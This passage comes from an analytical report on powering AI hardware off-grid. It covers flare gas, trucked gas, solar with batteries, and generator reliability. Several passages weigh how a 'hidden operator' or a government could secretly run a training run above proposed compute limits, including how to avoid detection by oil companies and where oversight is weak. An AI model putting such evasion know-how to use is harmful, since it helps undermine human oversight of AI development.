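Some of the computers were for AI. In late 2021, Crusoe (2021) offered customers space in its oil-field containers at 250 kW per module, with two power feeds and batteries to cover interruptions. It also planned a cloud service for machine learning on Nvidia graphics processors. Data Center Dynamics' *MCFI to build modular data center for flare gas mitigation* describes a 500 kW unit with 20 racks of Nvidia servers, meant for a North Dakota oil well. The manufacturer didn't name its customer, though the customer's business model matched Crusoe's. A 500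 kW supply would run 325 to 500 H100s.

None of these accounts mentions a large model trained at a well. Crusoe soon moved its AI business to rented space in conventional data centers, including one in Iceland, and then began to build its own. On March 25, 2025, Crusoe announced that it was selling its bitcoin and flare-gas operations to NYDIG, a bitcoin and power company, for an undisclosed price. About 135 employees would move to NYDIG.

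### Why did the AI business leave?

In *Powering the Future of AI, Responsibly*, Lochmiller and Cavness (2025) attribute the change mainly to the growing power needs of AI. Their planned AI data centers came to more than 10,000 MW, 40 times what they had built in the oil fields. In June 2026 Crusoe announced an agreement with the manufacturer Bergen Engines for about 750 MW of generation, three times the capacity of its whole flare fleet. The company is still pursuing its own power generation. It filed to build a gas line to the power plant at its Abilene campus in Texas, and it is trying solar power and batteries with the battery company Redwood.

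Communication was another obstacle. The satellite links that Cavness described carried 30 to 100 megabits a second with a delay of about 0.6 seconds, which was plenty for bitcoin machines. Sending a one-terabyte AI model to the site would take between 22 hours and three days, which is tolerable if it happens rarely. Training one model across hundreds of such containers would require far more traffic. Crusoe had up to 10 gigabits a second where it could get a fiber connection, but many wells are far from fiber.

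Reliability probably mattered as well. When the gas stops, a bitcoin miner loses a few hours of income, but a company that rents out AI chips also has its customers' jobs interrupted, and free fuel makes up for little of the loss from idle chips. Crusoe hasn't published a breakdown of these reasons, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

These reasons for leaving apply to a large commercial business, but a hidden operator might not share them. One 0.6 MW module could power 390 to 600 H100s. Five hundred H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest training limit in the first section, in about two months, well within the life of a decent gas supply. All the chips would be in one place, so the satellite link would not slow down the training. Crusoe's history shows that the power supply works at this scale, but not whether anybody could keep such a site secret from the oil company,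 which controls the gas and sends staff to the well.

### Other operators

Crusoe had competitors from the start. According to Mining Connection, Great American Mining ran more than 10 MW of bitcoin-mining equipment, about 4,000 machines, in the Bakken before Crusoe bought the company. In Canada, Upstream Data has sold oil producers small sheds of bitcoin machines powered by a gas generator.

In 2020, the Russian oil company Gazprom Neft hosted a container of cryptocurrency-mining machines at a field in western Siberia and ran it on associated gas. The project was tiny compared with Crusoe's fleet, but it is closer to what a government might do, because a state-controlled company owned the field and didn't need to persuade an independent well owner to cooperate or keep quiet.

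### How much gas is there?

Oil producers and gas-liquefaction plants flared 167 billion cubic meters of gas in 2025, the most since 2019. The World Bank derives the figure from satellites that detect the infrared glow of flares at night. If engines like the ones above burned all of this gas, they could supply about 73 gigawatts, enough for roughly 50 to 70 million H100-equivalents.

Nine countries account for 83 percent of gas flaring, according to Enerdata's *Global gas flare volumes rose by 6% in 2025 to 167 bcm* (2026). *Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring* (Anyaogu, 2026) gives totals for two groups of three countries. The remaining rows follow from these figures.

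| Countries | Gas flared in 2025 (billion m³) | Power it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Iran and Iraq | 84 | 37,000 MW |
| Venezuela, Mexico and the United States | about 30 | 13,000 MW |
| Libya, Algeria and Nigeria | just over 25 | 11,000 MW |
| All other countries | about 28 | 12,000 MW |

The satellite estimates are inexact but often better than the official numbers. Russia's statistics office reports that 25.1 billion cubic meters of gas were burned off in 2025, while the satellite estimate is about 30 billion. The gap was far wider in 2006, when the official count was 14.1 billion and the satellite estimate was 50.3 billion.

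Four of the nine countries, Iraq, Nigeria, Libya and Venezuela, were on the World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, the last edition before the bank split the list in two. A weak state may be less likely to notice or question a computing site in an oil field, but it is also a risky place to leave millions of dollars' worth of chips. Armed groups have seized oil fields in Iraq and Libya, so the government doesn't always control the gas. Russia and Iran were not on the list, but sanctions make it hard for both to import AI chips, and chips limit them more than fuel does.

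Much of the 73,000 MW is out of reach, partly because some of the gas is too scattered. Romsom and McPhail analyzed 2017 satellite data on 10,828 flares. The median flare burned 170,000 cubic feet a day, enough for just under 0.8 MW, so more than half of the world's flares could not run the reference site. But about 700 flares burned 61 percent of the gas. If the pattern still holds, these could supply an average of around 60 MW each, and the other 10,000 or so an average of less than 3 MW each.

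Small flares are often short-lived. Large flares last longer, but they are also the best candidates for a pipeline or a liquefaction plant, and they tend to belong to major or state-owned oil companies. Some of the gas comes from emergencies and maintenance, when a plant burns a lot for a few hours and then stops, so a flare that averages 1 MW over a year may be out for weeks at a time.

The amount of gas left can't be estimated well, but a government with its own oil company would need very little of it. One percent of Russia's flared gas could supply about 130 MW, enough for roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and two or three large flares would provide that much. A private group has to find one well with steady gas and an owner willing to share it, and the amount of gas flared worldwide hardly affects how difficult that is.

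### Is burning the gas in an engine cleaner?

Flare-gas companies say their work helps the climate, because flares let some methane escape unburned and methane warms the planet far more than carbon dioxide. A good flare destroys 98 percent of the gas, but strong winds, liquids or poor maintenance can let much more escape. Crusoe's systems burn 99.9 percent of their gas, according to Sacra's *Crusoe Energy*, which appears to repeat the company's own figure.

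Crusoe claims to have avoided emissions equal to 2.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by using 22 billion cubic feet of gas. If all of that comes from avoided methane, and a tonne of methane counts as about 83 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the flares would have had to leave 7 or 8 percent of the gas unburned. If the flares had met the target of burning 98 percent, the benefit would have been about a quarter as large. Gas engines also leave some methane unburned, often more than 0.1 percent. Critics add that the engines still release carbon dioxide and that selling waste gas gives oil companies another reason to keep drilling before a pipeline exists.

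### Gas by truck

Trucks can carry the gas to a site away from the well. The simplest method is to compress it to between 100 and 250 times atmospheric pressure and load it into steel or composite cylinders on a trailer. Holbrook and colleagues report that companies already supply gas this way to data centers that are waiting for pipelines.

According to Romsom and McPhail, a truck carries 250,000 to 440,000 cubic feet of compressed gas. The reference site would therefore need 180 to 320 deliveries a year, compared with 79 for diesel. A 100 MW site would need 50 to 88 trucks a day. A compressor that handles 1.4 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 6 MW of computing, draws 400 kW and costs around $500,000. Romsom and McPhail consider trucking compressed gas economic for up to about 5 million cubic feet a day, which would supply 23 MW, and for distances of a few hundred kilometers.

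Liquefied gas is much denser. Cooling the gas to about −160 °C shrinks it to a six-hundredth of its volume, so a single trailer can carry around 900,000 cubic feet. The reference site would need one trailerload every four days, about as often as with diesel. The smallest liquefaction plants process about 400,000 cubic feet a day, though most commercial ones are more than ten times larger. The liquid has to stay cold and slowly boils away in storage, so an owner can't leave it in a tank unattended for a year.

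If trucks delivered the gas, the computers could stay where they are when a well declines, because the trucks could load somewhere else. But the site would again depend on regular deliveries, and it would be difficult to store enough compressed gas to do without them. A month's supply for the reference site would fill 15 to 26 parked trailers, while a month's supply of diesel would fit in the space of three shipping containers.

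## How large must a solar and battery system be to run AI hardware around the clock?

Solar panels burn no fuel, so a site that runs on them doesn't depend on tanker deliveries or have to move when a gas well declines. But it needs much more land and equipment. Panels produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, when the computers still need power.

### The gap between sunlight and a constant load

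A winter night in the middle latitudes lasts about 15 hours, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*. Panels also produce less power than the site uses for about an hour after sunrise and another before sunset, so a battery has to power the site for around 17 hours. The battery is used every day, which keeps its cost per use low.

Winter is a much harder problem. The reference site uses about 720 MWh in a month, 42 times what it uses in 17 hours. To carry one month's supply from summer to winter, the owner would need 42 times as many batteries and would use most of them only once a year.

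Winter reduces solar output more at higher latitudes. Fixed panels in Las Vegas produce perhaps a quarter less in December than their average for the year. In Birmingham, England, the drop is about two-thirds, and in southern Finland it is more than 90 percent. A run of cloudy days can also halve output for a week in most places, including sunny ones.

### The reference site in Las Vegas

The reference site uses 24 MWh a day. The energy think tank Ember calculated what a constant load needs in Las Vegas, one of the sunniest cities in the United States. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) gives 5 kW of fixed panels and 17 kWh of batteries for each steady kilowatt on an average day. A kilowatt of panels, which is the amount that produces one kilowatt in full sun, must therefore yield about 4.8 kWh a day:

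24,000 kWh ÷ 4.8 kWh per kW = 5,000 kW of panels

Batteries lose about a tenth of the energy that passes through them. If 17 of the 24 MWh go through the battery, the panels have to produce 7 + 17 ÷ 0.9 = 25.9 MWh, which takes 5.4 MW of panels.

That is still only enough for an average day. In December, 5.4 MW of panels would produce roughly 19 MWh a day, and the site would run short most nights. When Ember simulated a whole year, it used 6 MW of panels for each megawatt of load and kept the battery at 17 MWh. This system met 97 percent of a constant load in Las Vegas and 99 percent in Muscat, Oman. At 97 percent, the reference site would fall short by 263 MWh a year, as much as it uses in 11 days.

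Six megawatts of solar takes about 10,000 large panels. Tilted panels need roughly 1 to 1.5 hectares per megawatt, because the rows must be spaced to avoid shading each other. The reference site would cover 6 to 9 hectares, or about 8 to 13 football pitches. The batteries take up far less room. The typical unit in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues) is a 38-ton container that holds 3.9 MWh, and five of these would be enough.

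| Site | Panels | Batteries | Battery containers | Land for panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 0.6 MW | 1.7 MWh | 1 | 0.6–0.9 hectares |
| 1 MW | 6 MW | 17 MWh | 5 | 6–9 hectares |
| 10 MW | 60 MW | 170 MWh | 44 | 60–90 hectares |
| 100 MW | 600 MW | 1,700 MWh | 436 | 600–900 hectares |

A 1 MW site would fit on a small farm. A 100 MW site would need 6 to 9 square kilometers, and its panels would be easy to see from above.

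### The same site under cloudier skies

In Birmingham, Ember's system of 6 MW of panels and 17 MWh of batteries supplies only 62 percent of a constant megawatt. That works out to about 2.5 kWh a day from each kilowatt of panels, half the yield in Las Vegas. An array sized for the yearly average would need nearly 10 MW of panels, and it would produce far too much in June and far too little in December.

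A kilowatt of panels in Birmingham yields roughly 0.9 kWh on a typical December day. The reference site would need about 27 MW of panels, covering 27 to 40 hectares, to generate the 24 MWh it uses each day. This would be enough only for typical December days, and a gloomy week could easily produce half as much.

In southern Finland, a kilowatt of panels yields about 0.2 kWh a day in December, so the array would grow to around 120 MW and cover more than a square kilometer. For most of the year, the owner would have to throw away nearly all of the electricity. At this latitude, a site needs wind turbines, a generator or both.

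### Why the last few percent cost the most

*How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (Vernon, 2024) models a 100 MW data center with 18 hours of batteries in four cities in Arizona and Texas. Vernon first sized the solar array to meet the full load on the gloomiest day of the year, then sized a smaller one with diesel generators helping on the worst days. The table scales his results to the reference site. The last column compares the smaller array's output on the gloomiest day with the site's needs.

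| City | Panels without a generator | Panels with a generator | Shortfall of the smaller array on the worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | 14.8 MW | 5.8 MW | 61% |
| Yuma | 17.7 MW | 5.3 MW | 70% |
| El Paso | 30.2 MW | 6.1 MW | 80% |
| San Antonio | 42.2 MW | 8.5 MW | 80% |

Vernon calls the model rough, and he ran it on a single year of weather. A longer record would include worse days and raise the figures for systems without a generator even further.

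He puts the generators' share of the year's electricity at about 1 percent, but the real share is probably several percent. His published code for San Antonio uses generators to cover the shortfall on the 50 gloomiest days. That shortfall would total 1 percent of the year's electricity only if the array fell short by an average of 7 percent on those days, and on the worst day it falls short by 80 percent.

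Even so, adding panels is a very expensive way to replace a generator. In San Antonio, the owner would have to add almost 34 MW. At $600 per kilowatt, close to Vernon's estimate for panels without grid equipment, they would cost $20 million, or $1.7 million a year over 25 years at a discount rate of 7 percent. If they replaced 4 percent of the site's electricity, each of those megawatt-hours would cost about $5,000, because nearly everything the added panels produced on days when the generator would have been idle would be surplus.

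Extra batteries have the same weakness. Ember later put the cost of storage at $65 for each megawatt-hour shifted from day to night, according to pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025). If that figure is based on one full cycle a day, a second battery used only ten nights a year would cost about $2,400 for each megawatt-hour shifted.

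Cheaper storage might change this. Crusoe has agreed to buy iron-air batteries from Form Energy that can deliver 120 MW for 100 hours, enough to get through about four days with little sun. Spector, in *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout*, reports that deliveries should start in 2027 and that the first commercial installation was still under construction in March 2026. A preprint, *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), proposes using surplus solar power to make hydrogen and storing it in underground salt caverns until winter. It estimates that this would save a 1,000 MW site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone, or about $126 per MWh. Few places have suitable salt, and a cavern would be far too large for a 1 MW site.

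### How much does round-the-clock solar cost?

Much of the later work builds on *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a December 2024 white paper by staff at three companies. The payments company Stripe conceived the project and helped with the modeling, and Scale Microgrids calculated the costs. Paces, a software company, searched the southwestern United States for suitable land near gas pipelines and found room for 1,200 gigawatts. Baranko, Campbell and colleagues (2025) later presented the work to the power industry in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*.

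The open-source calculator offgridai (2024) simulates solar output from local weather data, models how power flows between the panels, batteries, generator and computers, and calculates the levelized cost of electricity (LCOE). In one example, a 100 MW data center in El Paso has 250 MW of panels, 100 MW of batteries and 125 MW of gas generators. At 5 to 6 kWh a day per kilowatt of capacity, the panels could supply at most 50 to 60 percent of the load, so the generators would still supply a large share of the electricity.

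pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports a study which found that a system with 44 percent solar costs nearly the same as an off-grid gas turbine alone. A system with 90 percent solar costs more, but significantly less than the electricity Microsoft has contracted to buy from the restarted Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. The first 44 percent is cheap because the computers can use much of it directly while the sun shines. But *Data centre power costs are higher for firmed renewables than gas-based power*, by the consultancy CRU, finds that gas is cheaper than renewables with enough backup to be dependable.

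Newkirk and colleagues extended the calculator to the continental United States, which they divided into 4,378 hexagons. For each hexagon, they simulated a data center full of H100s hour by hour, with cooling suited to the local climate, panels that track the sun, and batteries replaced once, after 13 years. Their solar designs have no generator, so the panels and batteries alone must meet the required uptime.

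One of their designs, for 45,000 chips in eastern Colorado, has 399 MW of panels and about 1,190 MWh of batteries and runs 99 percent of the time. Scaled to the reference site, it has roughly 9 MW of panels and 26 MWh of batteries. A design for southern California scales to about 6.5 MW and 20 MWh. Both batteries hold more than one night's supply so that they can also cover cloudy days. They spend much of the year nearly full, which causes little wear, and lose only about 11 percent of their capacity before replacement.

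Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, but a conventional system converts the power to alternating current and back. In their main finding, Newkirk and colleagues estimate that cutting out these conversions lowers the cost of power by an average of 17 percent, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would put the average cost at around $410 per MWh for the conventional system and $340 for the direct-current one, both very high. The direct-current system is still the cheapest option in 70 to 89 percent of locations, but only after they add the value of getting the chips running sooner than a grid connection or gas plant would allow.

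*Techno-economic feasibility of a renewable baseload power supply for data centers*, a study from LUT University in Finland, describes an off-grid system that combines solar, wind, batteries and a backup plant to supply a constant 1,000 MW load in the Nordic countries. LUT University (2026) estimates the cost at €103 to €121 per MWh. The wind and solar capacity must be about seven times the load, and without flexible demand the backup plant must be able to carry the full load. The model doesn't include cooling or changes in the computers' demand.

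Ember's estimate for Las Vegas is $104 per MWh, a little less than LUT's lowest figure at mid-2026 exchange rates. But it covers only 97 percent of the load and includes no backup. Newkirk and colleagues' figure of $340 is an average over a whole country, much of it far cloudier than Nevada, for a system with no backup generator. These two differences probably explain a large part of the gap between $104 and $340.

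Battery prices explain some of the rest. Vernon assumed $350 per kilowatt-hour in early 2024, which would make the reference site's 17 MWh battery cost $6 million. TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember* gives a global price of $165 for 2024, which would lower the cost to $2.8 million, and a price of $72 in Saudi auctions in 2025, which would lower it to $1.2 million. Both prices exclude installation, which adds about $50 per kilowatt-hour in Ember's later work.

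*Energy Solutions for Data Center* (2025), a Duke University study of electricity for Meta's data centers, estimates that solar with batteries costs $25.11 per MWh, far below all the other estimates. This is hard to reconcile with a constant supply, because if 17 of every 24 MWh pass through a battery at Ember's $65 per MWh, storage alone adds $46 per MWh to the average cost. The study probably prices a solar farm that stores some of its output and delivers power when it can, with the grid covering the rest, so its figure is of little use for an off-grid site. According to the study, the result is also sensitive to construction costs and panel output.

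### Crusoe's solar data center in Nevada

Crusoe left the flare-gas business in 2025 and has since run AI hardware on solar power. In June 2025 it opened a small data center with the battery recycler Redwood Materials on Redwood's campus in Sparks, Nevada. Its batteries come from electric cars. They have lost too much capacity for driving but still work well enough in a field, where weight and space matter less. Spector's *Redwood Materials built record grid storage project using old EV batteries* describes 792 of them on cinder blocks under plastic sheets. Together they store 63 MWh.

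Cavness (2025), in *Powering AI's future*, reports that the panels lie flat on the ground and cover about eight hectares. Data Center Frontier's *Redwood and Crusoe Power AI with Circular Energy* gives the panels' capacity as 12 MW, but ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* gives 12 MW as the batteries' capacity. Panels laid flat and close together could reach 12 MW on eight hectares, so Data Center Frontier's figure is at least possible.

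Spector puts the computing load at 1 MW. If the panels do total 12 MW, the site had twice as much solar capacity per megawatt of load as Ember's Las Vegas system and nearly four times as much storage. The real load may have been higher, because Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025) reports 2,000 graphics processors, and 1 MW would give each only half a kilowatt.

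Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale* says that construction took just under four months and that the power system has been available 99.2 percent of the time. Crusoe (2026) reports the same availability over seven months of operation, which means about 41 hours of downtime. That is good for solar and batteries, but commercial data centers usually aim for 99.9 percent or better.

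Crusoe now says that its cloud service reached 99.9 percent availability by using the grid as a backup. In this report's terms, the solar plant is therefore behind the meter, not off-grid. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* described the site as off-grid at the launch.

In March 2026 the companies announced an expansion from four of Crusoe's computing modules to 24, with a total demand of 20 MW. Redwood's chief executive, JB Straubel, said that this would happen "on the same energy infrastructure". But 20 MW of computers need 480 MWh a day, and 12 MW of panels would produce less than 60 MWh even if they yielded as much as tilted panels in Las Vegas. The batteries could run the computers for about three hours. Unless the companies add many more panels, the expanded site will get most of its electricity from the grid.

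### A generator for the bad weeks

With a diesel generator for bad weather, the reference site could avoid most of the extra panels. The table shows how much diesel it would burn, assuming 0.27 litres per kWh as in the diesel section.

| Share from solar | Generator output per year | Diesel per year | 30,000-litre tankers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,760 MWh | 2.4 million litres | 79 |
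| 44% | 4,900 MWh | 1.3 million litres | 44 |
| 90% | 876 MWh | 237,000 litres | 8 |
| 97% | 263 MWh | 71,000 litres | 2 or 3 |
| 99% | 88 MWh | 24,000 litres | 1 |

At 97 percent solar, a year's diesel would fit in little more than one shipping container, so the owner could fill the tank before starting the computers and then go a year without a delivery. At 44 percent, a tanker would still have to come about every eight days.

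Solar reduces the fuel bill much more than the size of the generator needed. On the worst day in Vernon's four cities, the smaller arrays fall short by 61 to 80 percent. A generator that ran all day, charging the batteries while the panels carried part of the load, would need to deliver 600 to 800 kW, or the full megawatt in a Finnish winter. The owner also needs to start it early enough, because a generator that can supply only 80 percent of the load can't catch up once the batteries are empty.

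### Letting the computers stop

An owner could also do without a generator and switch off the computers when power runs short. A training program regularly saves its progress, so it can stop in the evening and resume in the morning. Stopping is harder if the chips serve users who expect answers at any hour. *Powering Flexible Data Centers with Off-Grid Renewable Hybrid Power Plants*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, distinguishes between work that must run at once, work that can wait a day or a week, and work that runs only when there is spare power.

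A thousand H100-equivalents running continuously provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year. The table shows how many chip-hours they lose when they run less, and how long they would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest of the proposed training limits.

| Running time | Chip-hours lost per year | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 29 days |
| 97% | 263,000 | 30 days |
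| 90% | 876,000 | 32 days |
| 60% | 3.5 million | 48 days |

If the reference site held only 650 H100s, the low end of the range in the first section, it would lose 570,000 chip-hours a year at 90 percent and 2.3 million at 60 percent.

A site that ran only 60 percent of the time could use a much smaller solar plant. In Las Vegas, it could run through the day and part of the evening with roughly 3.5 MW of panels and 7 MWh of batteries, instead of 6 MW and 17 MWh. The panels would cover 3.5 to 5 hectares.

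For a business, this is usually a bad trade. Vernon puts the cost of a data center with its servers at about $40,000 per kilowatt and a generator at about $800. Buying 1 percent more chips to make up for lost running time therefore costs $400 per kilowatt, less than a generator. If the site loses more than about 2 percent of its running time, a generator is cheaper, at least before fuel costs.

LUT's results lead to a similar conclusion. TaiyangNews' *LUT Study* reports that reducing the running time from 8,760 to 8,000 hours a year cuts system costs by 15 to 24 percent, and pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds* (2026) reports a cost of less than €80 per MWh at the best location. At the reference site, the shorter running time would save around $320,000 a year on electricity, but if the hardware cost $40 million and lasted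 five years, the idle hours would waste about $700,000 of its value a year.

Slowing the chips down sacrifices less computing than stopping them. A chip usually does more computing per unit of energy when an operator limits its power, so cutting its power by a third slows it by less than a third. Vernon suggests throttling the whole site on the 10 to 20 days a year when solar power falls short.

A hidden operator with only one training run to finish may not care about idle hardware. At 60 percent running time, the run to 10²⁴ operations takes 19 days longer, a short delay in exchange for needing no generator or fuel. The season matters more than the yearly average. In Birmingham, 6 MW of panels would supply less than a quarter of the power the computers need in December but nearly all of it in June. A thousand H100-equivalents could finish the run between May and August and stay off all winter.

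## Can an isolated power plant keep AI hardware running?

The fuel and equipment estimates so far assume that a generator delivers its rated power whenever the computers need it, but generators break down, stop for oil changes and react slowly when the load jumps. On a public grid, hundreds of other power plants make up for one that fails, while an off-grid site has to provide its own backup.

### What a grid supplies besides energy

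Grid operators run some power plants below full output and keep others ready to start, so that they can replace the output of a large plant that fails. Engineers call this reserve. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, put the American grid's average availability over ten years at 99.93 percent, or about six hours of outages a year.

Reserve takes seconds or minutes to respond. Until then, the grid relies on inertia. All the large generators on a grid spin in step, and their heavy rotors store energy. When demand rises suddenly, the rotors supply the difference by slowing down slightly, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate is:

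df/dt = −f × ΔP / (2E)

Here f is the frequency, ΔP is the sudden shortfall in power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. A 1 MW generator set might store 1.25 megajoules. If the computers' demand jumped by 200 kW, the frequency would start to fall at 4.8 hertz per second, so after a quarter of a second it would have dropped from 60 hertz to 58.8. The same jump would have no noticeable effect on the frequency of a national grid.

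Grids can absorb much larger shocks than isolated power plants can. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports that a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, in July 2026 prompted data centers to switch to backup power, removing more than 3,000 MW of demand almost at once. That was probably two or three percent of the load on the regional grid. An isolated site can lose a much larger share of its load whenever a training program pauses.

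The grid also supplies fault current, the surge that flows into a short circuit. Most circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the size of this surge. Holbrook and colleagues report that engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs, because they connect through inverters, which limit the current to protect their electronics.

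At 480 volts, the reference site draws about 1,200 amperes. A 1 MW engine could feed 6,000 to 12,000 amperes into a short circuit, while 1 MW of inverters would supply at most 1,400 to 2,400. The site can draw that much in normal operation. For example, if it is drawing 900 kW when a 100 kW cooling motor starts, and the motor briefly takes six times its normal current, the total reaches about 1,800 amperes. A breaker sensitive enough to detect a fault fed by inverters might therefore trip every time the motor starts, but a less sensitive one might fail to disconnect a real fault.

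The usual remedy is a synchronous condenser, a generator that spins without an engine and adds both inertia and fault current. It uses little power once it is up to speed. The solar site in Las Vegas might manage without one. Its batteries could need about 5 MW of inverters to absorb the midday surplus from 6 MW of panels, and together those inverters could deliver as much fault current as a 1 MW engine. The site would lose that advantage if the panels charged the batteries directly and the inverters only had to supply the computers.

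### Why AI training is a hard load

Chips training a model repeat a short cycle in which they calculate, using a lot of power, and then exchange results, using much less. Because all the chips wait for each other, they enter each phase almost together, and the whole site's demand rises and falls with them. Demand also drops when the program pauses to save its work or crashes. COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from a research group at the University of Texas, shows power measurements from eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model. Their demand swung by up to 60 percent within short periods.

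xAI encountered this problem at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which started on rented gas turbines and engines in 2024. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the load jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. If the site was drawing around 150 MW at the time, that was 7 to 13 percent of its load. A turbine and its generator share a long shaft that twists slightly under load, and pulses at the shaft's natural frequency make each twist larger than the last. Over time this can crack the metal. xAI responded with Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* puts them at 150 MW, as much as the site's first grid connection.

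A battery helps because its electronics can change output far faster than an engine's fuel system can. The generator supplies the average load, and the battery charges or discharges to cover the difference. *Dark Gigawatts*, a July 2026 analysis by the infrastructure-risk firm Occam Edge, cites a study by the equipment maker Vertiv in which the load on the generators could change by no more than about 1 percent per second. Faster swings falsely triggered the generators' fault protection, which disconnected the load.

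For the reference site, that limit is 10 kW per second. If the demand from its 800 kW of computers suddenly rose by 60 percent of their full power, or 480 kW, the generator would take 48 seconds to catch up. A battery would have to supply 480 kW at first and less as the generator caught up, for a total of only 3.2 kWh. A battery that can deliver 500 kW usually stores much more than this and still fits in one shipping container.

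Vertiv's limit applies to the system it modeled, and a small diesel plant might tolerate larger sudden changes in load. A diesel engine can inject more fuel immediately, while a gas engine's turbocharger first has to supply more air. But at a small site, one training run may use every chip, leaving no other jobs to even out its swings in power demand.

An operator can also smooth the load within the computing hardware itself. NVIDIA reports that capacitors and power controls in one of its newer racks cut peak demand by up to 30 percent in a test. In Microsoft's tests on older servers, limiting the chips' clock speed cut peak server power by 22 percent and performance by about 10 percent. Software can make chips run useless calculations while they wait, which steadies the load but wastes fuel.

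### How many spare engines does a site need?

N is the number of generators needed to carry the full load. With N+1, the site can lose one and keep running. With N+1+1, it can lose one while another is down for maintenance.

Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW data center with twenty-six 11 MW engines, or 286 MW in total. Normally, 23 engines run at about 80 percent of capacity, and the other three are in maintenance or on standby. If a running engine fails, the remaining 22 raise their output slightly. Nineteen engines could just carry the load, so the plant has seven more than the minimum.

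The second example uses nine 30 MW turbines. Seven run at about 95 percent of capacity, because turbines waste more fuel at part load than engines do. If one fails, the other six can supply only 180 MW, and the eighth needs five to ten minutes to start. A battery would have to supply the missing 20 MW for up to ten minutes, or about 3.3 MWh. Otherwise, some of the computers would have to stop.

Spare capacity also shrinks in hot weather. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15 °C, and Occam Edge cites vendor data showing that output falls 5 to 10 percent for every 10 °C above that. On a 45 °C afternoon, nine 30 MW turbines might therefore deliver only about 200 MW, leaving no spare capacity.

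Unlike a big campus, the reference site has a load small enough for a single engine to carry, so adding an identical spare doubles the plant's capacity. The table shows several engine arrangements, on the assumption that engines fail independently and that each is out of service 5 percent of the time, the upper end of the range that Occam Edge uses for turbine failures.

| Engines | Arrangement | Total capacity | Hours a year without full power |
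|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1 MW | No spare | 1 MW | 438 |
| Two of 1 MW | N+1 | 2 MW | 22 |
| Three of 1 MW | N+1+1 | 3 MW | 1 |
| Three of 500 kW | N+1 | 1.5 MW | 64 |
| Four of 500 kW | N+1+1 | 2 MW | 4 |
| Five of 250 kW | N+1 | 1.25 MW | 198 |
| Six of 250 kW | N+1+1 | 1.5 MW | 20 |

Four 500 kW engines are a better choice than two 1 MW engines, though they need more servicing. They provide the same total capacity with a fifth of the shortfall, and when they fall short, the site usually loses only a quarter or half of its power.

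The reference site has three 1 MW engines, which give it spare capacity equal to 200 percent of its load, compared with 43 percent in the 200 MW example. Using 250 kW engines would cut the spare capacity to 50 percent. A large fleet needs more than two spares, though. If it takes 25 engines to carry a 100 MW load and each is out 5 percent of the time, a fleet of 27 would have at least three engines out, and so fall short of the load, 15 percent of the time.

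Engines rarely fail independently, because a bad fuel delivery or a fault in shared controls or switchgear can stop all of them. Occam Edge describes two events on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, which has its own small grid. In 2021, a plant supplying 60 percent of the island's power failed, but batteries at four sites responded within 50 milliseconds, and less than 4 percent of customer load lost power. In January 2024, the same utility had the same batteries available, but the loss of generation at a single station blacked out the whole island.

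An owner with two 1 MW engines can run both or keep one off. Running both gives immediate cover if one fails, but it burns more diesel and doubles the engine hours. If the second engine stays off, a battery can power the site while that engine starts. A gas engine takes about ten minutes to reach full output, according to Pandey and colleagues, so the battery needs to store roughly 170 kWh. The battery that smooths the load could also serve as this backup. Occam Edge reports that a battery at the Fekola gold mine in Mali similarly allows three of the mine's six generators to shut down instead of idling.

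### Servicing and staff

An engine that runs all year accumulates 8,760 hours. Pandey and colleagues assume a minor service every 2,000 hours, which would typically include an oil change, new filters and new spark plugs. According to Holbrook and colleagues, large gas engines from Caterpillar and the Austrian manufacturer Jenbacher need work on their cylinder heads and valves at about 20,000 hours. They need a major overhaul at 60,000 to 80,000 hours, when mechanics strip the engine and replace worn pistons and bearings.

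| Work on a large gas engine | Interval | If it runs all year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor service | 2,000 hours | Every 12 weeks |
| Top-end overhaul | 20,000 hours | Every 2.3 years |
| Major overhaul | 60,000–80,000 hours | Every 7 to 9 years |

Diesel engines of this size often need an oil change every 250 to 500 hours, or 18 to 35 times a year. Dirty fuel, such as raw gas from an oil well, shortens the intervals.

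A short project can avoid most of this maintenance. A thousand H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 700 hours. A freshly serviced gas engine could run that long without another service, while a diesel engine would probably need one or two brief stops for oil changes. Over five years, each engine in constant use would need two top-end overhauls, and the owner would have to find people who could do them.

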